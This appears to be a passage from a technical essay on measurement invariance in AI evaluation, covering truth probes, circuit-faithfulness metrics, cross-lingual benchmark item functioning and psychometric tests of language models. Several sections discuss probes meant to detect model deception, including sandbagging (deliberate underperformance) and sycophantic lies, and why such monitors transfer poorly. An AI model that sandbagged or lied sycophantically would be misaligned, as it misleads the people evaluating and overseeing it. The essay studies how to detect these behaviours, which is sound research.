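D has the same gain and offset as A, but its AUROC is lower because its scores are noisier. A lower AUROC on a new dataset therefore does not prove that the loading differs. The same ambiguity arises in *The Score Is Not the Structure*. Its probe accuracy fell with typological distance, a measure of how differently languages are built (r = −0.74), and was at chance in four of the seventeen languages. The weaker transfer to distant languages could reflect poorer measurement in those languages rather than the lack of a shared representation.

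The gain in E is negative, so the probe almost always ranks a negative example above a positive one. Its AUROC of 0.002 is as far from chance as 0.998. A probe that tracked close association, as in Marks and Tegmark's example, could behave like this when applied to negated statements after plain ones. Reversing the sign of the scores would correct the ranking in E but make the ranking in A wrong.

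The probe's gain is a weighted sum of many loadings, so equal gains don't establish metric invariance. For example, if the probe's weights are (1, 1), loadings of (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give a gain of 2. The difference in loadings may not matter to someone who only wants to use that probe, but it would matter to someone who wanted to train another probe or steer the model.

A reversed gain is equally weak evidence that two datasets have nothing in common. If the loadings are (1, 1) in one dataset and (1, −3) in another, a probe that sums the two coordinates has a gain of 2 in the first and −2 in the second, but a probe that reads only the first coordinate has a gain of 1 in both.

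### The ladder in research on circuits

Mechanistic Validity is an online framework for judging claims about circuits, small sets of components that researchers believe carry out a particular task inside a network. It sorts existing measurement methods by the part of a claim they can support, and introduces no new ones. Its unsigned specification, dated May 2026, includes measurement invariance as one of six criteria for trusting an instrument.

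The framework's main example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues (2022) found in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", and the circuit consists of 26 attention heads, components that move information between words, that seem to produce it. When the researchers replaced the activity outside the circuit with averages, the circuit still produced 87% of the full model's preference for the right name, a percentage called the circuit's faithfulness.

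Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* is about whether a faithfulness score of 0.85 on one task means the same as 0.85 on another, such as subject-verb agreement. The score might be easier to reach on one set of prompts. The page states the factor model and defines the configural, metric and scalar rungs much as psychometricians do. For circuits, equal intercepts mean that a circuit with no true effect gets the same baseline score in every model or task.

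The proposed tests do not estimate loadings or intercepts, however. One test scores a set of circuits under two conditions and checks whether their order stays the same. Under the framework, a rank correlation above 0.9 counts as "strong invariance" and means that comparisons between the conditions are valid. Psychometricians use "strong invariance" for the scalar rung, which a rank correlation cannot establish. Suppose five circuits score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in one condition and exactly 0.2 less in the other. The rank correlation is 1, yet the intercepts differ by 0.2. Squaring the scores would also preserve their order but change the distances between them.

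A sound metric can also fail the test. If each circuit's true quality is the same in both conditions, the metric works identically in both, and the errors are independent, then the expected correlation between the two sets of scores equals the metric's reliability. Mechanistic Validity accepts a reliability of 0.7. With normally distributed scores, this implies a rank correlation of about 0.68, just below the framework's 0.7 cutoff for violated invariance.

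A circuit's true quality should change from task to task. A circuit that copies names should score well on the task with Mary and John and badly on verb agreement, and a circuit for verb agreement should do the opposite, so an accurate metric would reverse their ranking between the two tasks. If the ranking stayed the same, then probably either one circuit performs a general function that both tasks need, or the metric measures something other than circuit quality.

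For absolute scores, the framework adds an analysis of differential item functioning and counts non-invariance as substantial if the analysis flags more than 20% of the items. This comes closer to a test of intercepts because it compares items at the same level of the abstract variable, but it requires a way to match those levels. If every prompt scores 0.2 higher in one condition and the analyst matches circuits by their total scores, no single prompt stands out.

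Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* contains a different test, for prompt templates. It uses a Welch analysis of variance to check whether average scores differ between sentence structures, and p > 0.05 counts as a pass. But measurement invariance does not require equal averages, so the test can fail an accurate metric or pass a biased one. If a circuit truly recovers 80% of the behaviour on one template and 60% on another, an accurate metric will show the difference and fail, while a metric that wrongly adds 20 percentage points on the second template will pass.

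Another weakness of the pass mark is that a small sample makes it easier to reach. If two templates' average scores differ by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each, the metric passes with ten prompts per template (p is about 0.28) but fails with a hundred (p is below 0.001).

Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* recognises the distinction between the two kinds of difference, allowing scores to differ between model sizes if the cause is a measurable difference in the model rather than a property of the instrument. But its pass condition omits this exception and requires scores on matched circuits to differ by no more than their standard deviation across random seeds. Criterion M2 also includes a test that trains a classifier to identify a circuit's components from the weights of GPT-2 Small, then requires it to do better than chance on another model. Success suggests that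 some of the same structural cues work in both models, which is at most evidence for the configural rung.

In practice, the evidence can be even weaker. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the circuit for Mary and John "Partial" for invariance because researchers identified the same circuit with two orders of the names. That supports a common structure across two templates, but it doesn't show whether one point of faithfulness means the same amount in both.

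The framework's most useful practical suggestion is to measure a baseline in an untrained copy of each model. Mechanistic Validity gives an example in which the baseline is 0.44 for GPT-2 Small and 0.29 for Pythia, another language model, and the trained versions score 0.04 and 0.02 higher. It calls these gains directly comparable and offers subtracting the baseline as a substitute for full invariance testing. If the score is τ + λη and η is zero in the untrained model, the subtraction removes the intercept τ but not the loading λ. If one unit of the mechanism raised the score twice as much in GPT-2 Small as in Pythia, gains of 0.04 and 0.02 would represent mechanisms of equal strength.

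According to the same page, comparisons between models require at least metric invariance. Metric invariance is too weak for comparing raw scores, which also requires equal intercepts. It is enough for comparing gains over a baseline, provided the untrained model measures the intercept. Subtracting the baseline can therefore replace the requirement of equal intercepts, but the researcher still has to show that the loadings are equal.

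## Benchmark items across languages, prompts and populations

Item response models describe the chance of a right answer with an S-shaped curve, since a straight line would eventually predict a chance above 100%. Dhar and colleagues fitted three of them to their benchmark data. In each, θ is the ability of a language model, and the other letters describe one item:

- one-parameter model: P = σ(θ − b)
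- two-parameter model: P = σ(a(θ − b))
- three-parameter model: P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability of a right answer, and σ is the function that turns a probe's score into a probability. Since σ(0) is one half, the difficulty b in the first two models is the ability at which a language model has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a sets how steeply the curve rises. If an item has b = 1 and a = 2, a rise in ability from 0 to 2 lifts the chance of success from 12% to 88%. With a = 0.5, the same rise lifts it only from 38% to 62%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that a flat curve implies that even some highly able models failed the item. The guessing parameter c is the chance of success at very low ability. It should be near zero when a model has to produce a number, as in MGSM, but it can be substantial in a multiple-choice test such as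 MMLU.

The two-parameter model has the same linear form as the factor model, but on the log-odds scale. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, write the log-odds of a right answer as aθ + d, where the discrimination a corresponds to the loading and d to the intercept. The difficulty is b = −d/a, which depends on both. If two versions of an item have the same difficulty of 2 but discriminations of 1 and 2, their intercepts are −2 and −4. Equal difficulties therefore imply scalar invariance only if the discriminations are also equal. The one-parameter model sets every discrimination to 1, so it assumes metric invariance without testing it.

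All three models also give each language model a single ability, which may be too simple. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analyses 1,348 language models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of them, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differ by only seven right answers across 5,761 items, but one does better at ordering adjectives and the other at a logic puzzle. The study places language models and items on a map, where a language model does better on nearby items than its overall ability and their difficulty would predict. Items close together on the map often share a correct answer, such as "Yes", or the label of the correct option, such as "A". Some of what looks like ability may therefore be a preference for certain answers, and a prompt format with different labels could change which language models benefit from that preference.

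### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers from different groups who have equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Psychometricians call a true difference in ability between the groups "impact".

Wallin and Huang write the gap in log-odds between two groups as δ + γθ, where θ is ability. If γ is zero, the gap is the same at every ability and the differential item functioning (DIF) is uniform, which corresponds to unequal intercepts. If γ is not zero, the discriminations differ and the DIF is non-uniform. For example, with δ = 0 and γ = −0.5, the item is harder in the second group for models of above-average ability and easier for those below average. A comparison of average success could miss this difference. DIF does not prove that an item is unfair, but it is a reason to examine the item's content.

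To separate DIF from impact, a researcher needs an anchor item, which is assumed to work identically in both groups. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items whose log-odds in one group are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 higher than in the other, at equal ability. A researcher who wrongly uses the fifth item as the anchor sets its difference to zero and overestimates that group's average ability by 0.8. The first three items, which work identically in both groups, then look 0.8 harder for that group, and the fourth looks 0.2 harder. This description and the correct one predict exactly the same answers. In both, the fifth item is 0.8 easier for that group relative to the first, and the anchor only determines which of the two items is said to have DIF.

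### The same questions in other languages

Dhar and colleagues fitted each of the three models separately to 53 sets of answers, one for each language version of MGSM and one for each combination of language and subject area in Global MMLU. The 159 fits drew on 568,900 answers. To see whether the item parameters carried over, they ranked the items by each parameter in each language and compared the rankings. Their main statistic, Kendall's W, is 1 when every language gives the same ranking. The results for MGSM were:

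| Parameter | Model fitted | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | One-parameter | 0.544 | 0.50 |
| Guessing | Three-parameter | 0.408 | 0.35 |
| Discrimination | Two-parameter | 0.185 | 0.10 |

Agreement on discrimination is even weaker than it looks, because W is above 0 when the rankings are unrelated. With m languages and an average rank correlation of r, W equals (1 + (m − 1)r)/m, so eleven unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.09. In Global MMLU, with seven languages, unrelated rankings would give about 0.14, and W for discrimination ranged from 0.134 to 0.319 across subject areas.

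Noise in the estimates does not seem to explain the low agreement. Dhar and colleagues repeatedly split the 102 models at random into two halves and fitted each half separately in the same language. The discriminations from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.10 between languages. Some of that 0.61 may come from related models landing in both halves, but related models also appear in every language, and agreement between languages was still low.

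Agreement on difficulty varied between pairs of languages, with a correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Dhar and colleagues removed all the Indo-European languages to check whether similar languages were inflating the overall figure. W rose slightly, from 0.544 to 0.560, and they concluded that the agreement did not depend on those languages. But W also rises when there are fewer languages. Converting W to an average correlation with the formula above shows that the remaining languages still agree, but less than the full set. The average fell from 0.50 to 0.45 on MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 on Global MMLU.

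Dhar and colleagues then tested individual items for DIF relative to English, using difficulties from the one-parameter model. On MGSM, their anchors were the 63 items whose difficulty rank varied least across the eleven languages. They used these anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, then calculated how far the difficulty of each of the other 187 items had shifted. They adjusted the significance tests for multiple comparisons.

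On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items shifted significantly. The rate ranged from 34% to 63% and was highest in both Swahili and Telugu. On Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%, but the rate was 69% in Swahili and between 21% and 27% in the other five languages. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. Among items that shifted significantly, the average change was about 38 points.

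In Global MMLU, items on science and medicine had more stable difficulty rankings than items on other subjects, with an average correlation of 0.59 against 0.49. Dhar and colleagues infer that translation affects scientific questions less. The item-level test suggests the opposite for part of this group, since it flagged 45% of items in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the highest share, and 24% in the humanities, the lowest. Both results could be correct if the scientific items differ more in difficulty to begin with, because a large shift in difficulty would then be less likely to change their order.

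Individual items can shift between languages without much changing the ranking of models. Dhar and colleagues chose half the items using difficulties from a one-parameter model fitted in one language, then ranked models in another language on those items. For models not used in the fitting, this ranking had a median correlation of 0.949 with the ranking from the full benchmark on MGSM, and 0.877 on Global MMLU. The MGSM figure is little evidence of the quality of the chosen items, because a random half already reproduces the ranking within a language with a correlation of about 0.96. But it does suggest that many of the shifts cancel out in a total score.

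### Why stable ranks do not establish equal parameters

As with the scores of circuits, items can have the same ranking in two languages but different difficulties. If the hardest item has a difficulty of 2 in English and 4 in Swahili, its rank is the same, but a model of ability 2 has a 50% chance on it in English and a 12% chance in Swahili. Ranks can also understate agreement. If many items have almost the same difficulty, small errors in the estimates can change their order even when each item's true difficulty is the same in both languages.

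Parameter ranks can be compared across separate fits because they do not depend on the unit or zero point of each scale. But a test of invariance would fit all the languages together and measure how much the fit worsens when the parameters are constrained to be equal across languages. A W of 0.185 for discrimination makes it unlikely that MGSM would pass at the metric rung. A W of 0.544 for difficulty does not settle whether it would pass at the scalar rung, even if the metric rung held.

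The item-level test comes closer to a test of equality, but it uses the one-parameter model, which assumes equal discriminations. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 in both languages, but its discrimination is 2 in English and 0.5 in Swahili. A language model of ability 0 then has a 12% chance of answering correctly in English and a 38% chance in Swahili. The one-parameter model needs difficulties of 2 and 0.5 to reproduce these figures. If most language models have abilities near 0, the item will therefore appear 1.5 units easier in Swahili, although only its discrimination differs. Dhar and colleagues could not test discrimination directly because they found no set of items with stable discriminations to use as anchors.

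Their choice of anchors is partly circular. They picked the items that looked most stable and then tested the rest with the same answers. This has several consequences:

- The tested items are the less stable three quarters of the benchmark. If none of the anchors shifted, the 48.3% corresponds to about 36% of all 250 items.
- A stable rank does not guarantee a stable difficulty. The easiest problem can become much easier and still rank first, so very easy and very hard items have an advantage in the selection.
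- The usual error rates assume that the researcher chose the anchors in advance. Wallin and Huang warn that they generally fail when the same data supply both the anchors and the tests.

Despite this circularity, the result is informative, because changes in the items' relative difficulty are visible whichever anchors are used. On MGSM these changes are large. An item's difficulty rank had an average standard deviation of 48.5 places across languages, compared with about 70 for random rankings. It remains unclear which items moved, because if the anchors moved together and most of the 187 tested items kept their difficulty, the test would flag the wrong items. There are better ways to choose anchors, but all of them need some assumption about how stable the items' difficulty is.

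Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from specific items and is not inherent to a language. But the test cannot rule out a language-wide effect, because a shift shared by all the items would appear as a difference in ability.

### Prompts as groups

Prompt formats can serve as groups too. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, collected models' answers to benchmark questions while varying prompt details such as the delimiters, the symbols that label the answer options and the wording of the instructions. A doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026), uses these data to study five open-weight models under 6,005 prompt configurations. It treats each configuration as a group and introduces a method, PrismEval, to analyse these groups.

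Changing a prompt can affect both the difficulty of a task and the ability of the model, whereas sorting people by country does not change the people. Suppose a new format lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 0.5. If this happens to only one model, on every item, that model probably handles the format badly. If it happens to every model on only one item, the format has probably made that item harder, perhaps by making the question ambiguous. If it happens to every model on every item, a researcher cannot tell from the answers whether ability fell or difficulty rose.

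"Ability" here means what a model can do under a given prompt, much as "reasoning in Swahili" means how well it reasons in that language. If "ability" instead meant a fixed capacity of the trained network, all three cases would be measurement effects.

Item difficulty is hard to estimate separately for each group because there are so many groups. If each of the five models answers an item once per configuration, a researcher has only five answers from which to estimate its difficulty in that configuration. PrismEval gives each prompt variable, such as the choice of delimiter, an overall effect that applies wherever that choice occurs, rather than estimating thousands of unrelated difficulties. It models whatever these effects leave unexplained for a particular item as a random item effect drawn from a common distribution.

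The thesis finds that scores depend strongly on the prompt and that some models are more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks shows additional, task-specific shifts in difficulty, which the thesis attributes to ambiguity in those tasks. If that is right, prompts differ from translations, for which Dhar and colleagues found shifts in a third to a half of the tested items. But the two rates are not directly comparable, because PrismEval first removes the overall effects of the prompt variables and uses only five models. In simulations, the method recovered the true parameters accurately when there were enough prompt configurations, which supports the estimates for these five models but provides little evidence about how other models respond to prompts.

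### Comparing people with language models

A language model given a test designed for people may lack the variable that the test measures. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-item questionnaire on five personality traits. Each model answered it as 100 different personas. Before comparing the language models' loadings or intercepts with those of people, they needed a factor model that fitted the answers. They judged fit partly by the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, and required at least 0.95.

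With one factor per trait, GPT-4's best CFI was 0.78 and the human CFI was 0.79, so this factor structure was too simple for people as well. Splitting each trait into three narrower facets raised the human CFI to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's to 0.55. When the questionnaire's creators added a factor for the general tendency to agree, the human data reached an acceptable fit or came very close. For the language models, the software could not find a solution. Sühr and colleagues therefore had no basis for a multi-group test, even of configural invariance.

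Part of the problem was that the models agreed with opposite statements, such as being extraverted and being introverted. On another questionnaire, fewer than one in 200 human respondents did this as much as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did. Standard reliability figures did not reveal the problem. Llama 2 scored 0.94 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly a scale's items vary together, but its CFI under the one-factor model was only 0.49. Newer models may answer differently.

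Matching averages can mislead in the same way. Sühr and colleagues note in their later position paper that human averages on these traits lie near the middle of the five-point scale. A respondent who gives the same answer to every item can also average near the middle, because the scoring reverses items that describe the opposite trait. If half the items are reversed, answering "agree strongly" to everything gives 5 on half the items and 1 on the other half, for an average of 3.

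In the position paper, Sühr and colleagues also compare loadings for one item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4 without personas, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in the human answers and 6% in GPT-4's. They treat this as evidence that the item does not measure the same thing in both groups. But these are standardised loadings, which also depend on how much the respondents differ on the trait. Even if the item worked identically in both groups, with equal residual variances, the loading would drop from 0.60 to 0.25 if the trait's variance were about one-eighth as large across the GPT-4 runs. Repeated runs of one model could easily vary that little. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 items, which the researchers had to drop.

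*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls factor fit and invariance "trivial and irrelevant" as measures of how well a model simulates personality, since human data often fail the same tests. The human CFI of 0.79 confirms that this happens, which is a good reason not to rank language models by their fit. But it does not make comparing average scores any safer, because when the factor model fails in both groups, their scores have no common scale.

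### Narrow spread and the scalar rung

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, studied "digital twins", models that are given a person's earlier survey answers in the prompt and predict that person's answers to new questions. The twins' answers varied much less than the people's. Zhang and Ma argue that this makes scalar and strict invariance structurally difficult to reach, because a difference in spread carries over into the intercepts and residual variances, so they did not run those tests.

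Whether the argument holds depends on how the spread narrows. If the twins merely differ less on the trait, every rung can hold, because the ladder allows the trait's variance to differ between groups. The outcome changes if the model pulls its answers towards some middle value. In this invented example, three items have loadings of 1 for people, and the twins' answers move halfway towards either the middle of the scale or each item's own human average. The table shows the average answers when the trait is at zero, the human mean.

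| Respondents | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Twins, halfway to the middle of the scale | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Twins, halfway to each item's average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |

Both sets of twins pass the metric test, which cannot detect loadings that all shrink by the same proportion. Twins whose answers move towards the middle of the scale fail the scalar test, because the average of their first item rises by 0.5 while that of their third falls by 0.5, and no single shift in the trait can produce both changes. Twins whose answers move towards each item's average pass the scalar test. Both sets fail the strict test, because halving the spread of the answers cuts the residual variance to a quarter. A narrow spread therefore makes scalar invariance hard to reach only when it also changes the items' averages relative to one another.

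Zhang and Ma instead used a network method. It links two items if their answers remain related after accounting for all the other items, then finds clusters of items. The configural test is whether people and twins produce the same clusters. An item's "loading" is the total strength of its links within its cluster. On a 44-item questionnaire answered by more than 2,000 Americans, most twins reproduced the five personality clusters, either fully or after some items were removed. None reached metric invariance with people, and more than half the items had significantly different loadings. On a 60-item questionnaire answered by 702 people, fewer than half the items had significantly different loadings.

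These network loadings summarise how strongly items are related to one another, not how much an answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. Comparing them therefore cannot settle whether there is a common unit in the factor model's sense. The study is good evidence that the twins' answers have a different structure, but it does not answer the question about intercepts.

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, ran the full sequence of invariance tests. In each of four studies, they had GPT-4o-mini impersonate about 300 British people, specifying age, gender and usually ethnicity, and compared the answers with those of real samples. At each step, they accepted invariance if the CFI fell by no more than 0.01 and another index of misfit stayed within its limit.

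The first study, on awareness of climate change, did not reach configural invariance. The second, on confidence with information technology, did, with a CFI of 0.953. Constraining the loadings to be equal lowered the CFI by 0.016, which Cipriani and colleagues counted as partial metric invariance. Constraining the intercepts as well lowered it by a further 0.031, so scalar invariance failed. In the last two studies, they developed new questionnaires from the simulated answers and then gave them to real people. Both studies reached scalar invariance, although the distributions and variances of the scores differed markedly.

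A difference in spread therefore does not always prevent scalar invariance between people and a language model. The two successes may be partly due to the researchers choosing items partly because they produced a clear factor structure in the model's own answers. The two existing questionnaires were not designed this way, and both failed.

Even scalar invariance would not make the simulated respondents accurate copies of real people. In the second study, each simulated respondent had the age and gender of a real one, but the agreement between their scores was only 0.19, where 1 is perfect. Cipriani and colleagues note that high agreement was unlikely, because age and gender are weak predictors of a person's confidence with technology.

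## Does the same direction carry the variable in every dataset?

Taken literally, Meredith's definition of configural invariance would require that if truth raises, lowers or doesn't affect an activation coordinate in one dataset, it does the same in all the others. Researchers usually test the weaker condition that the same direction places true statements above false ones in every dataset.

They train a probe on one dataset and measure its AUROC on another. They also need the AUROC of a probe trained on the second dataset itself, because no probe can transfer to a dataset whose activations contain nothing to find. The configural rung can fail in four ways:

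| Failure | Probe trained on the target dataset | Probe trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No readable variable in the target | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 |
| Unrelated directions | High | Near 0.5 |
| Several variables under one label | High | High on some datasets, low on others |
| Reversed sign | High | Well below 0.5 |

An average over many transfers can hide these patterns, since AUROCs of 0.1 and 0.9 average to 0.5. In a small 2026 test of deception probes on five open models, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset and 0.468 across datasets. The cross-dataset average is near chance, but probes trained on role-play had a reversed sign on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), scoring between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models. The role-play data were free dialogues and the sandbagging data were multiple-choice answers, so the difference in format may have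 caused the reversal.

### Where probes transfer

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, concluded that the direction for truth differs between tasks. They had the model Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Another language model marked the answers, and they trained probes to predict from the activations at the end of each answer whether it was correct. Probes transferred among three datasets of factual questions, but most other transfers failed, including those between the biology or arithmetic datasets and the rest.

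Marks and Tegmark's probe classifies statements that somebody else wrote as true or false, while Azizian and colleagues' probes predict the model's own mistakes, so "true" means something different in each case. A model may get a biology question wrong because it never learned the fact, and a word problem wrong because it made a calculation error. There is no obvious reason why a probe that detects one kind of mistake should detect the other, even if the network represents the truth of statements the same way in every dataset.

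Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only a few of the 3,584 coordinates. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates. This is weak evidence that the datasets differ in which loadings are zero. When several coordinates carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the others, and small differences in the data can decide which. A plot of the activations also showed a separate cluster for most tasks. This means that the tasks have different average activations, but truth could still move the activations in the same direction within each cluster.

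Ying and colleagues had more success with statements. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four, and a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical statements. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model switches to the user's answer, and on "expectation-inverted" lies. In expectation-inverted lies, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. The score of about 0.55 on these lies matches neither a probe that tracks literal truth, which would score near 0, nor one that tracks honesty as the labels define it, which would score near 1.

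Some of the successful transfer could come from wording. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the statements for every kind of truth except the ethical one, then made them false by several methods, including adding "not" or "no". A probe that detected negation would therefore have some success on all four of those kinds. The ethical examples come from an older collection and have a different format, so transfer to them is harder to explain this way.

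Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the score a predictor can achieve from simple inputs such as the wording, without the model's activations. When he computed floors for four well-known probing studies, including one on truth, some of their claims held up and the text itself largely explained others. He also recommends a ceiling, the best score anyone could achieve from the full input. In one of his experiments, where small networks had to combine the results of several scientific studies, a probe's R² (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the distance from floor to ceiling on the original data and 82% on the new data, so its score fell because the new data was less informative, not because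 the representation was worse.

Transfer also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B, before the training that turns it into a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues found a similar drop in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 0.74 to 0.59. In two Qwen models, the probe directions for sycophancy and the other kinds of truth moved apart only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so the finding partly depends on how they fitted the probes.

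The label "deception" may cover several variables. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on identical factual sentences that followed either an honest or a deceptive instruction, then tested them on ten deception datasets. Probes trained with a generic instruction had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative to that instruction, chosen on a small validation set, raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from probes for specific types of deception such as bluffing or concealment, raised it to 0.797.

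The last figure overestimates what matching achieves, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winner by its score on the test data. The best of many probes will usually beat the average one even if they differ only by chance. Some matches do make sense, though. On questions where the model lies under pressure despite knowing the answer, the generic probe scored 0.374 and a probe trained with an instruction about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Probes trained on the target datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained much more information than any transferred probe extracted.

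A variable can also split into the same parts in every dataset. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* included statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and found a signal for statements that are neither true nor false, separate from the signals for "true" and "false". If all three signals behave alike across datasets, configural invariance can still hold, but with more than one abstract variable.

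It is rarer for a probe to find no readable variable at all. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting the cities in a list, and varied the list's length. A probe trained and tested on these statements was almost perfect when the list had two cities, but its AUROC fell to about 0.8 with three or more. For sums with three operations, presented with a question about their correctness, the AUROC was only 0.59. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could solve these problems. If it couldn't, its activations would not represent the correct answers, and the low scores would be due to the model's lack of ability rather than where it stores truth.

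The researchers found that probes could transfer between very different datasets when the model could probably solve the problems. At layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on single-operation sums scored an average of 0.96 on three kinds of statement about cities. Shared wording can hardly explain this, because the equations and statements have almost no words in common. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred poorly to the same statements until the researchers added a question before each one about whether it was correct. Its average then rose to 0.96 as well. The prompt can therefore affect whether two datasets appear to share a direction.

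### Reversed signs

A reversed sign looks like the most serious failure. Poulis and colleagues found one when they trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements, but their AUROC on negated statements was near 0 in layers 4 to 10 before recovering in the middle layers.

Two directions can explain both the reversal and the recovery. The first is general and separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The second also separates them, but its sign flips when a statement is negated, like the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark described. The next table lists invented loadings on these two directions, in that order. The probe's weights equal the loadings for plain statements.

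| Layer | Loadings, plain | Loadings, negated | Gain on plain | Gain on negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 5 | −3 |
| Transitional | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 8 | 0 |
| Later | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 5 | 3 |

The gain on negated statements is the square of the first loading minus the square of the second, so it is negative whenever the direction that depends on negation is stronger. Measurements by Poulis and colleagues fit this account. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more than the other.

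The reversal doesn't rule out a common direction, since a probe that used only the first coordinate would work in every row. But training only on plain statements doesn't favor that coordinate over a stronger one that works equally well on those statements. Adding negated statements to the training set would favor the first coordinate.

The choice of layer may also affect a comparison between models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they probed only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues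 found the two directions equally strong in the chat version of the same model. Probes at a later layer might have succeeded on more topics. Bao and colleagues also used a lenient criterion, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

On statements about animals, simple probes scored 1.0 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B but only between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights. This rules out the explanation that the probes were constructing a truth direction by themselves.

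A dataset's labels can also reverse a probe's sign. A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. In its training data, the false statements were the ones labelled honest. If the probe learned partly to detect falsehood, it would rank ordinary statements backwards even though the network represents their truth in the usual way.

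### What a joint probe can show

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their datasets together. It did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe, including on the two kinds of lie where the others had failed. They take this to confirm that general truth directions exist and that training on a single dataset fails to find them. Azizian and colleagues also trained a joint probe, which did nearly as well as the probes trained for each task. But they drew the opposite conclusion, because adding together the weights of the seven separate probes worked about equally well.

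A joint probe can succeed even when the datasets have no direction in common. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, each with noise of standard deviation 1. In dataset A, true and false statements differ only on the first coordinate, where true ones average 6 higher. In dataset B, they differ only on the second, where true ones again average 6 higher. The loadings, (6, 0) and (0, 6), are at right angles.

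A probe with weights (1, 0) has an AUROC above 0.999 on A and exactly 0.5 on B, and a probe with weights (0, 1) does the reverse. Their sum, (1, 1), has a gain of 6 on both datasets because it picks up the variable from the first coordinate on A and from the second on B. The other coordinate adds only noise, which raises the total noise from 1 to √2, but the AUROC is still about 0.999 on each dataset.

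The ratio of gain to noise falls slowly as the number of datasets grows. If k datasets have equally strong signals in directions at right angles to each other, the ratio falls by a factor of √k. A layer with thousands of coordinates has room for many such directions.

The success of the added weights doesn't establish that the directions are orthogonal either. Azizian and colleagues argue that overlapping probes would interfere when added. Probes pointing in opposing directions would, but seven identical probes add up to a probe with the same direction. The next table compares two invented cases with seven datasets each. In the first, each dataset has a loading of 6 on a coordinate of its own. In the second, each also has a loading of 2 on a coordinate common to all seven. Each separate probe's weights equal its dataset's loadings.

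| Probe and test | AUROC, nothing shared | AUROC, weak shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset's probe on its own dataset | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| One dataset's probe on another dataset | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Sum of all seven probes on any of the seven | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Sum of six probes on the seventh dataset | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The joint probe does almost equally well in both cases, but the leave-one-dataset-out test in the last row clearly separates them because the probe's training data excludes the test dataset. If the datasets share no direction, adding more of them to the training set leaves the score at 0.5.

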